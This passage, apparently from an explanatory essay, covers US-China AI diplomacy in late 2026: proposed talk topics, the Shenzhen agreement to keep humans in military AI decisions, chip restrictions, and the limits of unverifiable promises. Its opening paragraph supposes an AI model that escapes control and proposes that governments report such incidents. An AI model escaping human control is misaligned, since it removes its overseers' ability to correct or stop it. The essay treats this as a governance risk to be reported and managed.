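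Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible subjects for the next round of US-China AI talks in a commentary published by 华尔街见闻 as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk and how quickly each must report a model that escapes control. The account also called for consequences for a government that fails to report, which would be a first, limited form of enforcement.

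Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

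VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Fearon's argument gives the least reason to believe promises that nobody can check. The agreement would still help a little if it made officers in both countries slower to hand decisions to machines.

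The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for November 27, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, they kept competing over AI. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

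Dividing the future by agreement would require agreed shares, inspections and a way to hold the stronger side to the deal, and the announced agreements contain none of these. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a grand bargain, or even an arms control treaty for AI, very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

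Modest agreements have led to larger ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. If AI develops as fast as AI companies expect, the United States and China may not have nine years to move from modest agreements to larger ones.

Personal friendship between leaders is a poor basis for a lasting agreement, because leaders leave office. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the truce in the two countries' trade war was due to expire even earlier, on January 10, 2027.
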